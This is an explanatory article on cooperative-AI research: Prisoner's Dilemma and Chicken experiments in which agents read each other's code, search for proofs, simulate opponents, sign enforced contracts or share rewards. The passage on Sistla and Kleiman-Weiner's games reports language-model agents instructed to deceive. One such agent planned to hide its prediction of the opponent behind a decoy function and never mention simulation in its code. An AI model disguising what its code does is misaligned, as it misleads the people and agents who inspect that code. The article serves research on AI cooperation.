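# Test games that give AI agents code inspection, binding commitments, contracts and self-modification

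## Why give test agents abilities they do not yet have?

Researchers who study how AI agents interact often use small games from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An agent here is any program that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a simple learning algorithm or a large language model like those behind chatbots. In some studies, the experimenter gives the agents an ability they mostly lack outside the game, such as reading another agent's code or making a contract that nobody can break, and observes what they do with it.

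Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran an experiment of this kind in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). Two language-model agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each agent wrote a plan in ordinary language and turned it into a Python program, which played ten rounds on the agent's behalf. Each program received the full text of the other program as an input, so it could search its opponent's code for signs of cooperation and act on what it found. After the ten rounds, the agents saw the scores and each other's code, and both rewrote their programs. Each run had ten such cycles.

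The added rule creates an affordance, which is an action or a piece of information that an environment makes available to an agent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes affordances from a system's inherent capabilities. Internet access, for example, is an affordance that lets the same system do more. A granted ability is one that an agent has in an experiment only because the experimenter wrote it into the rules, the prompt or the surrounding code. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's game, writing Python is the model's own skill, while seeing the opponent's Python is a granted ability. Deleting the rule would remove that ability without changing the model.

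### The game underneath

The base game is the game before anyone adds an ability. It is usually a social dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The payoffs below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares ways of getting language models to cooperate. Every later worked example uses the same payoffs. The first number in each cell is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

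| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A gets 1 more by defecting in either case, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

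Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning the only set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. If both players defect, one who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. If both cooperate, one who switches to defection rises from 2 to 3, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Nor are the outcomes where only one player cooperates, because that player can rise from 0 to 1 by defecting. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The same argument applies because the payoffs have the same order, but raw scores from the two experiments are not comparable.

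Without added rules, language models mostly play as the theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o, telling each to maximise its own points. The newer models defected almost every time, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in three other social dilemmas. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The newer models cooperated so rarely that if they cooperate more after the experimenter adds a rule, it is hard to argue that they would have done so anyway.

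### The commitment problem

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that better understanding or communication would not help the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither lacks information. A could promise to cooperate, but B would have no reason to believe it, because A gains 1 by breaking the promise. This is a commitment problem: an agent would benefit from making a credible promise or threat but cannot make one. The paper gives an example from traffic, in which one driver wants to cross several lanes and another would make room, but only if the first driver were certain to keep moving and not stay in the gap.

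A commitment device is anything that removes an agent's later options or makes them less attractive, so that others can rely on what it announced. Dafoe and colleagues call a device soft if it changes the agent's incentives, as a fine does, and hard if it takes the option away, as when an invading army burns its boats and can no longer retreat. In the payoffs above, defecting gains an agent at most 1, so a fine on defection works once it exceeds 1.

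Devices also differ in who has to agree. A unilateral device needs consent only from the agent it binds, while a multilateral device, like a legal contract, needs consent from several parties. An agent might insist on a multilateral version of the fine. If A alone accepts a fine of 1.5 for defecting, A will cooperate, B will defect, and A gets 0. If both accept it, both cooperate and each gets 2.

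The last distinction in the taxonomy, between unconditional and conditional commitments, is the one that matters most in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If A commits to cooperate whatever B does, B gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so B defects. If A commits to defect, B gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B defects again. No unconditional commitment by one player leads to mutual cooperation, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also notes. But suppose A commits to cooperate if and only if B does. B then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates.

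Unconditional commitments can still be powerful in other games. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver visibly cannot turn the wheel, the other's best choice is to swerve, and the first driver gets the larger payoff. If both drivers lock their wheels, they crash. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments dual-use for similar reasons, since it can support treaties but also extortion and brinkmanship.

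Conditional commitments are harder to build. When both players move at once, A cannot see B's move first, so A's commitment has to depend on something else, such as B's own commitment or B's source code. Agents then have to reveal their strategies or their code, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* describes as possibly impractical. Human institutions sometimes make conditional commitments through public pledges. Dafoe and colleagues cite a compact in which US states each promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same.

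### The case for granting abilities early

Software agents may be able to hand over a readable copy of how they make decisions, which people cannot do. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) builds a research agenda on such differences. Another is that people routinely copy software, so an agent may well meet a near-copy of itself. In one of the paper's examples, two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to spend. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar and has no stake in the other town's streets. If both pay for street cleaning, the result is worth 30,000 units to each fund. If both pay for work on global warming, it is worth 40,000 to each. If one cleans its streets while the other pays for work on global warming, the result is worth 50,000 to the first and 20,000 to the second,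 so the funds are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If AI systems managed both funds and donors had insisted on open code, each system could read the other's code before spending anything.

Software may also become better than people at binding itself. Dafoe and colleagues mention cryptographic protocols, trusted hardware and self-executing "smart contracts" as ways to hand a commitment over to a machine. Software might also be able to prove that it has forgotten a secret, which a person cannot do. *Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses programs that run exactly once and then provably delete their secrets, and argues that such guarantees are becoming practical for AI agents inside secure hardware. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that because credible commitments are often useful, someone will have an incentive to build systems that can make them.

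Current agents cannot yet make commitments that others can rely on. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) put language-model agents in scripted workplace chats and tested whose word they would accept as cancelling a promise. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering let anyone cancel a promise by telling them directly. Nearly all the models resumed a cancelled promise when a bystander told them to. Giving the agents an explicit rule about who may release a promise, and a record of which promises still stood, helped correct these failures. Without the rule and the record, a counterpart would be unwise to rely on such an agent's announcements.

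A researcher who wants to know how agents would bargain with readable code or binding promises has to wait for those abilities or supply them. Waiting would leave the theory untested. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described program equilibrium, in which programs that read each other can sustain cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that until recently, work on such games consisted of theoretical analysis. Language models that write code made experiments possible. Dafoe and colleagues argue that cooperation depends heavily on existing conventions and protocols, so a society that deploys many AI systems before it understands how they cooperate could get stuck with poor conventions and protocols.

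*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* gives a more modest reason, treating extreme transparency and credible commitment as a kind of upper bound on how well advanced agents, or people with advanced technology, could reach efficient outcomes. This reason seems the easiest to defend, because it holds even if no one ever builds the perfect ability. Still, agents may fall well short of that bound in actual play. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points to earlier work in which agents that could read all of each other's code reached unstable or counterintuitive outcomes.

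An experimenter who writes a perfect ability into the rules learns how agents behave under that rule. The results may show little about abilities that agents develop or that institutions supply, because those would probably be partial and open to doubt. How much this limits the results is an open question.

### What goes into a test game

The choice of base game already affects what an experiment can show. The Prisoner's Dilemma appears often in the text that language models train on, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this familiarity may be one reason their models did best in it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner added the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coloured coins. A player earns 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points when the opponent takes one. It has no famous strategy to copy, so the agents have to work out more for themselves.

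The test adds a move or information to the base game, such as a button that signs a contract or the text of the opponent's program. Tewolde and colleagues require that every addition leave the original moves available and create no new points, so agents can always ignore it and play as before. Under these rules, the addition makes cooperation a stable option, but it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect, so the agents have to find cooperation themselves.

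The experimenter can also vary how much information the agents get. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) write in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the earlier literature treats transparency as a fixed feature of the environment, and that full transparency is a strong assumption. Someone dealing with a deployed model may be able to send it questions but not see its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program probabilities over which program its opponent might be, and vary how informative those probabilities are.

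Enforcement is the easiest part to overlook because it usually takes only a few lines of the experimenter's code. If a contract requires a defector to transfer 2 points, the environment transfers them immediately, without a court, and the agent cannot refuse. In a game with readable programs, the experimenter likewise guarantees that the program the opponent reads is the one that runs. Outside the laboratory, someone else would have to provide that guarantee.

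Agents' instructions can change the result even when the rules stay fixed. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, three different instructions. Some agents were told simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some that they could deceive where it helped. The agents wrote noticeably different programs under the three instructions, so findings about a model in such a game partly reflect the prompt it was given.

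Finally, the experimenter decides which agents play. Reinforcement-learning agents start with little or no knowledge and learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, often over millions of steps. Their designers have to build them for a particular set of rules, so it is hard to say what "the same" agent would be under different rules, as Tewolde and colleagues observe. Language models can read new rules in English and play at once, but they bring what they absorbed in training. The pairing also matters, because agents that run on the same model may find it easier to anticipate each other than agents from rival companies would. Tewolde and colleagues matched every model against every other partly to see how cooperation fares in a mixed population.

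### Four families of granted ability

Experiments on visibility let an agent learn how another agent decides. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting.

With contracts, the agents agree on a rule that transfers reward between them according to their actions, and the environment carries it out. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has language-model agents negotiate the terms themselves. One of its motivating problems is a deal in which one side contributes early and benefits only later, so the other side can take advantage in between. Players can also delegate to a mediator, a third party that acts for them according to a published plan.

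Self-binding experiments let an agent restrict its own future actions, either through a single promise it cannot break or in steps. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which players take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has done so before continuing. They suggest this may suit software, since two agents could alternately commit lines of code that rule out certain strategies.

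In the remaining family, the experimenter changes an agent's goals or code, or lets the agent change them. For example, a surrogate goal is an extra goal meant to draw threats towards something that the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for) does not care about. In related work, researchers look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents play that leave every principal at least as well off as before, whatever the original outcome would have been.

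## What happens when agents can read each other's code?

An open-source game has two layers. In the upper layer, two designers, who may be people, companies or language models, each choose a program to submit. In the lower layer, the two programs play the base game, and each designer receives whatever its program earns. Tennenholtz looked for Nash equilibria in the upper layer, which are called program equilibria. In a program equilibrium, neither designer could earn more by submitting a different program while the other's program stays the same.

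U_A(p, q) is A's payoff when A submits program p and B submits program q. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if U_A(p, q) ≥ U_A(p′, q) for every program p′ that A could submit instead, and the matching inequality holds for B. Duclaux and colleagues also require that every program finish running and output a move against every other program. Two programs that each wait for the other's move would violate this condition.

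Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when agents can read each other's code. If B submits a program that ignores its input and always defects, A can do no better than submit the same program. But code inspection also adds new equilibria, and some of them are cooperative.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's cooperative program, which Duclaux and colleagues call CliqueBot, compares the opponent's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise, which takes almost no reasoning.

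If both designers submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each designer gets 2 under the payoffs in the earlier table. If B submits a different program, the texts differ and A's CliqueBot defects. B's program then earns 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so B gets at most 1 instead of 2. B could get 3 only if B's program defected while A's cooperated, but A's program cooperates only with a copy of itself, which would cooperate too.

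The program cooperates only if the two texts are identical. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a single added comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores, is enough to make it defect. B's version, with the comment, also finds that the texts differ and defects, so two designers who both wanted to cooperate conditionally get 1 each. To avoid this, they would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, and designers who can coordinate that closely may not need the trick.

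A more robust program would have to respond to what the opponent's code does, regardless of how that code is written. It could try to prove something about the code or run it.

### Cooperating on proof

Bárász, Christiano and colleagues took the first route in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Their method for working out what such programs do assumes unlimited time and memory. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a version that a real computer could in principle run. Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It works as follows:

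1. DupocBot receives the opponent's source code. Its designer has set a limit, k, on the length of proofs in characters.
2. It goes through all strings of up to k characters in alphabetical order. For each one, it checks whether the string is a valid formal proof that the opponent will cooperate with DupocBot.
3. If it finds such a proof, it cooperates. If it runs out of strings, it defects.

A formal proof is a text that a simple program can check line by line against fixed rules. Critch and colleagues assume the rules are sound, meaning that nothing false can be proved with them. DupocBot therefore never cooperates with a program that is about to defect, so its designer never gets 0 and its opponent never gets 3. The most an opponent can get is 2, by cooperating in a way that DupocBot can verify. If two DupocBots cooperate with each other, neither designer can do better by switching programs,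 so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Both copies cooperate if k is large enough, though this isn't obvious. Each copy cooperates only after it finds a proof that the other cooperates. It seems that such a proof would have to show that A proves that B proves that A proves, and so on for ever, which doesn't fit into k characters. Critch and colleagues gave about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty around five minutes to discuss the question, and about 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

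The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It says that a proof system that can prove the statement "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" can also prove X. For most claims this doesn't help, because the system can't prove the "if" statement, but with DupocBot it can. Let X be the claim that both copies cooperate, and suppose X has a short proof. Both copies go through every short string, so both find the proof, and their code then makes them cooperate. So if X has a short proof, X is true. This argument uses only the text of the program, so the proof system can carry it out too. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove X, so both copies find that proof and cooperate.

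The original theorem ignores the length of proofs, which matters for a program that stops after k characters. Critch's 2016 paper gave a version with length limits. The proof avoids the infinite chain by using a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate". Critch and colleagues concede that readers may find this unsatisfying because the sentence is hard to relate to anything the programs do.

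The same logic can also produce defection. Critch and colleagues define CupodBot, a mirror image of DupocBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other despite this default. If a short proof of mutual defection exists, both copies find it and defect, so Löb's theorem applies again. Each designer gets 1, while two copies of the more suspicious DupocBot would have earned them 2 each.

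The limit on proof length also matters. Against a program that always defects, a CupodBot limited to proofs of 10 characters cannot prove that its opponent will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Even very short programs can be hard to predict. Critch and colleagues could only conjecture what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026 with a computer-checked proof.

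DupocBot fixes CliqueBot's weakness because it can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own, and in principle with programs written in other languages. One example is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. DupocBot and this program cooperate with each other, as do two copies of this program. But if the opponent's code is so tangled that DupocBot can't prove anything about it within the limit, DupocBot defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated.

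The search is also very slow. With an alphabet of only 26 letters, there are more than 10^141 strings of 100 characters, and useful proofs are longer than that. Critch and colleagues reply that the program need not search alphabetically. If it tries the known proof of mutual cooperation first, both copies finish in a fraction of a second. This is a fair reply, but it requires some of the advance coordination that proofs were meant to make unnecessary. Their paper lists as an open problem whether two copies of DupocBot could finish their searches and cooperate on an ordinary computer. They guess that the copies could, but leave open how much the two programs could differ.

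Critch and colleagues also apply the idea to human institutions. If two companies have inspected each other's policies thoroughly, and each will cooperate once it is confident that the other will, a signed statement predicting that both will cooperate might be self-fulfilling, even though nobody enforces it. But two institutions that get along mainly because neither understands the other might turn on each other once they can inspect each other's policies. The analogy is loose, because people in a company don't search for formal proofs, but it does give a reason to consider what kind of agent one has before making it transparent.

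### Running the opponent's program

The other repair is to run the opponent's code to see how it would play. In the simplest version, two programs that both do this never finish, because A's program runs B's, which runs A's again, and so on.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that breaks the loop at random. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) describes it under its original name, εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε (epsilon), the program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against εGroundedFairBot and copies the result.

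Suppose ε is 5%, and both designers submit this program. A's copy has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it simulates B's copy, which follows the same rule and may simulate A's copy in turn, and so on. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the average chain is 1/0.05 = 20 runs long, counting the first. The chain always ends eventually, with a copy that cooperates. The copy that simulated it cooperates in response, as does every copy above that, so both designers get 2.

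Now suppose B submits a program that always defects. A's program cooperates outright 5% of the time, so B gets 3. The other 95% of the time, A's program simulates B's and copies its defection, so B gets 1. On average, B earns 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, well short of 2.

B also earns less by defecting some of the time than by always cooperating. With these payoffs, a player's expected payoff is 1, plus twice the probability that the opponent cooperates, minus the player's own probability of cooperating. If B's program cooperates with probability p, A's program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95p, so B earns 1 + 2(0.05 + 0.95p) − p, or 1.1 + 0.9p. B's payoff rises steadily from 1.1 when it always defects to 2 when it always cooperates.

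A's designer loses a little against a constant defector. A's program gets 0 in the 5% of cases where it cooperates outright, so it averages 0.95, while DupocBot would get 1. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chain longer. At 1%, a constant defector earns only 1.02, but two copies need 100 runs on average.

Simulation needs no proof system or theorem, and Oesterheld argued that it also takes less computation than proof search. Critch and colleagues dispute this, because a program that tries promising proofs first can skip the nested simulations. I expect the answer to vary by program.

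### Reinforcement learners that predict each other

People who knew the theory designed all of these programs. Hutter tested whether reinforcement-learning agents could find something similar by trial and error.

Two agents played a single-round game repeatedly and adjusted their policies after each game. Each policy consisted of four probabilities. One was the probability that the agent would base its move on a prediction of the opponent rather than ignore the opponent. The other three were its probabilities of cooperating when it ignored the opponent, when it predicted cooperation, and when it predicted defection. To prevent endless mutual prediction, Hutter required each agent to ignore its opponent at least 0.1% of the time. Oesterheld's program is one of the policies the agents could learn.

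Hutter also varied how the agents learned. A naive learner shifts its policy in whatever direction would raise its payoff if the opponent's policy stayed the same. An opponent-aware learner also considers how a change in its own policy will affect what the opponent learns next. Hutter used two existing opponent-aware methods, LOLA and SOS. Both have a setting for how large a learning step the agent expects its opponent to take.

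In the Prisoner's Dilemma, naive learners ended up always defecting, although they could predict each other perfectly, while opponent-aware learners mostly cooperated. Hutter ran 100 experiments of 1,000 learning steps for each setting. Mutual cooperation was almost certain when the agents expected their opponents' learning steps to be about three times as large as they really were. Two LOLA learners with that setting averaged 29.8 points, compared with 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection. When the expected steps were much larger, cooperation was less reliable but still the most common outcome.

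Naive learners could not even sustain cooperation when Hutter started them close to Oesterheld's program. Against an opponent that nearly always copies, cooperating unconditionally works slightly better than copying, because a copier sometimes repeats a rare defection and sets off more of them. So both agents gradually stopped basing their moves on predictions. Neither then had much reason to cooperate, and cooperation declined after a few hundred steps. Opponent-aware learners avoided this because they accounted for how unconditional cooperation encourages the opponent to defect.

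The results were worse in Chicken. In Hutter's version, each driver gets 30 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. If neither swerves, they crash and both get −30. When two naive learners played, one came to always swerve and the other to always go straight. Opponent-aware learners sometimes got their opponent to swerve, in some cases by committing to go straight. When both tried this, they could crash.

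Crashes became common when Hutter both used the simplified formulas from the original papers on LOLA and SOS and set the expected steps high. Each agent then kept going straight because it expected the other to give way. With the exact formulas, two SOS learners did no better or worse than naive ones, and two LOLA learners often both swerved at intermediate settings. So transparency did not force the agents into the worst outcome, but it did little to help them decide who should swerve.

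Hutter's main result in the Prisoner's Dilemma was that opponent-aware learners cooperated robustly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner later cited the study as showing that transparent reinforcement-learning agents do not converge to cooperation. That is true of the naive learners and of much of the work on Chicken, but it contradicts the main result.

Hutter's code calculated exactly how each agent would respond to the other, so the agents never had to read or interpret anything. This is feasible when a policy consists of four numbers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* explains why it would be hard with ordinary neural networks. A network may have millions of weights, so a second network would need an enormous input layer to take them in. If the first network also took in the second's weights, it would need more weights of its own, and the second would have to grow again.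 Weights are also a poor description of behaviour, because two networks can behave alike with very different weights. Source code is shorter, and language models have been trained on a great deal of it.

### Can language models read strategic code?

An agent can make use of its opponent's code only if it can tell what the code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this ability with their SPARC benchmark, which uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod, a public library of Python programs. The model being tested reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to get the right answer.

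Names and comments could give the answer away, so they prepared two harder versions. In the masked version, they removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies with meaningless labels. In the obfuscated version, they also replaced the names of variables and functions with random strings. Some of the results were:

| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
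| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, answering at once | 56.4% | 58.1% | 43.6% |

The best models scored only a few points lower without the names, so they were mostly following the logic of the programs. Reasoning before answering helped every model tested both with and without it. Programs that make random choices were harder to classify.

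These scores need some care, since guessing gets many yes-or-no questions right. The strategies also come from a well-known library, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that writing about them in the training data may have affected how models write strategic code. More importantly, the test is about how a program treats an unconditional cooperator. In an open-source game, an agent needs to predict how the opponent's program will treat the agent's own program, which may in turn be reading the opponent's, and SPARC includes nothing as hard to predict as two DupocBots playing each other.

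The models are also old. OpenAI's o4-mini and the others in the table date from 2025 or earlier, as does Kimi-K2, which played the games described below. Newer models probably read code better, but they wouldn't necessarily cooperate more. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defected more than GPT-4o in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Writing a best response to an opponent's code

A model that can read a program may also be able to write a good response to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* tested this with o4-mini and two agents. The model read one agent's program, which stayed fixed, and wrote a program for the other agent. The experimenters ran the two programs together, gave the model the scores and any error messages, and let it revise the program it had written. Then the agents swapped roles.

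The method worked immediately in three simple games. In one of them, the Climbing Game, both players get 11 points if they pick the best pair of actions, but lose 30 if one of them picks the neighbouring action. The agents reached the best pair straight away. In a harder task, where two agents had to move around a grid and collect food together, the results varied widely and got worse late in training. The procedure kept the best pair of programs it had found, which came from the sixteenth step.

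All of these tasks were cooperative. In the three simple games, both players always received the same payoff, so neither could gain by defecting. The results therefore show that a model can coordinate with a program it has read, but not whether it would cooperate when it could gain by defecting. The language model read the opponent's code while writing its program, but the finished programs did not read each other's code when they ran. CliqueBot and DupocBot work because they check the opponent's actual program during play.

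*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another 2025 model, wrote programs to play rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws and a small version of poker. At each step, it received the code of the strongest programs so far, or a summary of what they did, and wrote a program to beat them. The researchers tested the resulting programs against 43 hand-written rock-paper-scissors programs that the model had not trained against.

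When the model could revise losing programs, its average score was 160 if it saw code and 99 if it saw summaries. Worst-case losses were similar, at 38 and 32, with wide margins of error. Both average scores were far better than the −109 of a conventional reinforcement-learning baseline. The study doesn't test cooperation, because these games offer no opportunity for it, but the results suggest that readable code can help an agent whose only aim is to win.

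### Language models writing programs in a social dilemma

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's own games come closer to the theory, because each program received the opponent's current code while it played, and the base games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, were social dilemmas. Kimi-K2 wrote the programs under the plain, cooperative and deceptive instructions described earlier. The researchers ran each pairing ten times in both games.

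The language model could read the opponent's code between cycles, and its program could read that code during play. The researchers measured how much the programs themselves read by tracing the opponent's code through each program and checking whether it affected the program's decisions.

This kind of reading peaked in the first cycle, when the agents had no history to go on, and then fell sharply in both games. The agents still reacted to each other. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But now the language model reacted between cycles, while the programs themselves relied on what had happened so far in the match.

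In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler. Many were variants of Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move. Tit-for-Tat works because the match lasts ten rounds, and it doesn't need to read the opponent's code. So these agents may have cooperated for the same reason people do in repeated games. The experiment has no single-round version, which would help show whether the cooperation came from repetition or from reading code. In Tennenholtz's game the programs meet only once, so the opponent's code is the only thing a program can respond to.

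In the Coin Game, which has no such simple solution, the programs mostly grew more complex. One deceptive agent's opponent always headed for the nearest worthwhile coin, so the agent planned a program that would predict the opponent's next step and choose its own move to suit. It meant to hide the prediction behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and never to mention simulation in the code. The finished program had no decoy, but it gave the prediction step a bland name. It used a copy of the opponent's rule that the model had written into it and never examined the opponent's code during play, so it would have failed if the opponent had changed the rule in the meantime.

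Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. All three kinds of agent scored highest against cooperative agents, which the other two kinds exploited only moderately. Cooperative agents wrote mostly defensive programs. The judge counted feints using each agent's private plan as well as its code, so an opponent reading only the code might have missed some.

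Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then estimated which instruction would come to dominate a large population, using replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over from any starting mix. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents. They suggest that cooperation survived in this game because Tit-for-Tat is easy to program, while cooperating in the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time.

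They describe these end states as approximate program equilibria, which seems generous. In a program equilibrium, no agent could earn more by switching to another program. Here, only three instructions competed, and the model calculated their success from a fixed table of average scores. A fourth instruction, or a program written to beat the winners, might have changed the result.

A smaller experiment in the same paper revisits the problem with CliqueBot. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code is similar to their own, without requiring an exact match. The model wrote the two programs in each match in response to separate requests, with no chance to coordinate their text. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both cooperated, both cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

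An exact-copy rule would probably have failed here, since two separate requests are unlikely to produce the same text. The prompt also suggested falling back on a strategy such as Tit-for-Tat when the comparison was inconclusive, so similarity may not explain all of the cooperation. One suggested comparison was to count how often the words for cooperating and defecting appear in the code. A hostile designer could fill a program with cooperative words and still have it defect, but these matches included no such opponent, only other programs written to the same instructions.

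## Do enforced contracts make agents cooperate?

An agent that can read its opponent's code still has to work out what the code will do. A contract avoids this problem by changing the payoffs. Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, but first sign a contract that requires anyone who defects to give the other player 1.5 points. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the cooperator gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. If both defect, the transfers cancel and each still gets 1.

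| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 1.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperating now earns A 0.5 more in both cases, so A doesn't need to predict B, and mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium. As with the earlier fine on defection, the payment has to exceed 1.

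Both players also have a reason to sign. If either refuses, they play the original game and get 1 each, and if both sign, they get 2 each.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell introduced this example in *Get It in Writing* (2023), with every payoff 3 points lower. They used it to explain a general way of adding contracts to games between reinforcement-learning agents.

### What the environment supplies

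One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. The environment runs this process, monitors every action and transfers points as the contract requires. An agent can still defect, but it cannot prevent the resulting transfer.

Edward Hughes and colleagues had earlier used contracts in reinforcement learning that committed agents to particular actions rather than to payments. Christoffersen and colleagues explain the drawback with a game called Cleanup. Agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, and cleaning earns nothing. An agent would never agree to a contract that only required it to clean, because it would give up apples for nothing. If the others pay it for each piece of waste it removes, everyone can gain. A contract that dictates actions also requires the designer to program a cleaning routine, whereas a payment lets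 the agent learn how to clean.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out that even payments for particular actions can be hard work to specify, because an agent may need to decide on a transfer for every combination of actions in every situation. They propose a single agreement, made before play, to share a fixed proportion of all rewards. Suppose A and B each agree to hand over 40% of whatever they earn in the original Prisoner's Dilemma. A lone defector keeps 60% of 3, or 1.8, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. A lone cooperator receives 40% of 3, or 1.2, which is more than the 1 it would get by defecting. Any share above one third makes cooperation dominant. The environment can enforce this agreement by tracking only rewards, not actions. In some games with many players, though, the players would have to share almost all of their rewards before cooperating earned them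 more than defecting.

### Who gets the gains

Christoffersen and colleagues also prove a theorem about games in which every agent sees the whole situation and one agent proposes the contracts. If that agent can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest total reward it could get. The set has to include penalties as large as anything an agent could earn in the entire game. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that stays stable from every later point in the game, so no agent relies on a threat it would not carry out.

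The proof assumes that agents accept any contract that leaves them strictly better off. This is reasonable, but an agent that expects someone else to veto gains nothing by accepting. In the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, all the agents sign at the same time, and they count everyone refusing as an equilibrium.

A high total reward can also be split very unevenly. Contracts in this theory may include a payment on signing. In the example above, A could propose the same 1.5-point penalty and add that B must pay A 1 point to sign. Both would then cooperate, and A would get 3 points and B would get 1. B would also get 1 without a contract, so B loses nothing by accepting. In the theorem's equilibria, the proposer takes the whole gain from the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who care about fairness could limit the size of transfers, though this might lower the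 total reward.

Letting several agents propose contracts is not a simple fix, because the guarantee then fails. One agent might use its own contract to steer the game to a point where it would do well even if it refused the next proposal, so the next proposer has to offer it more.

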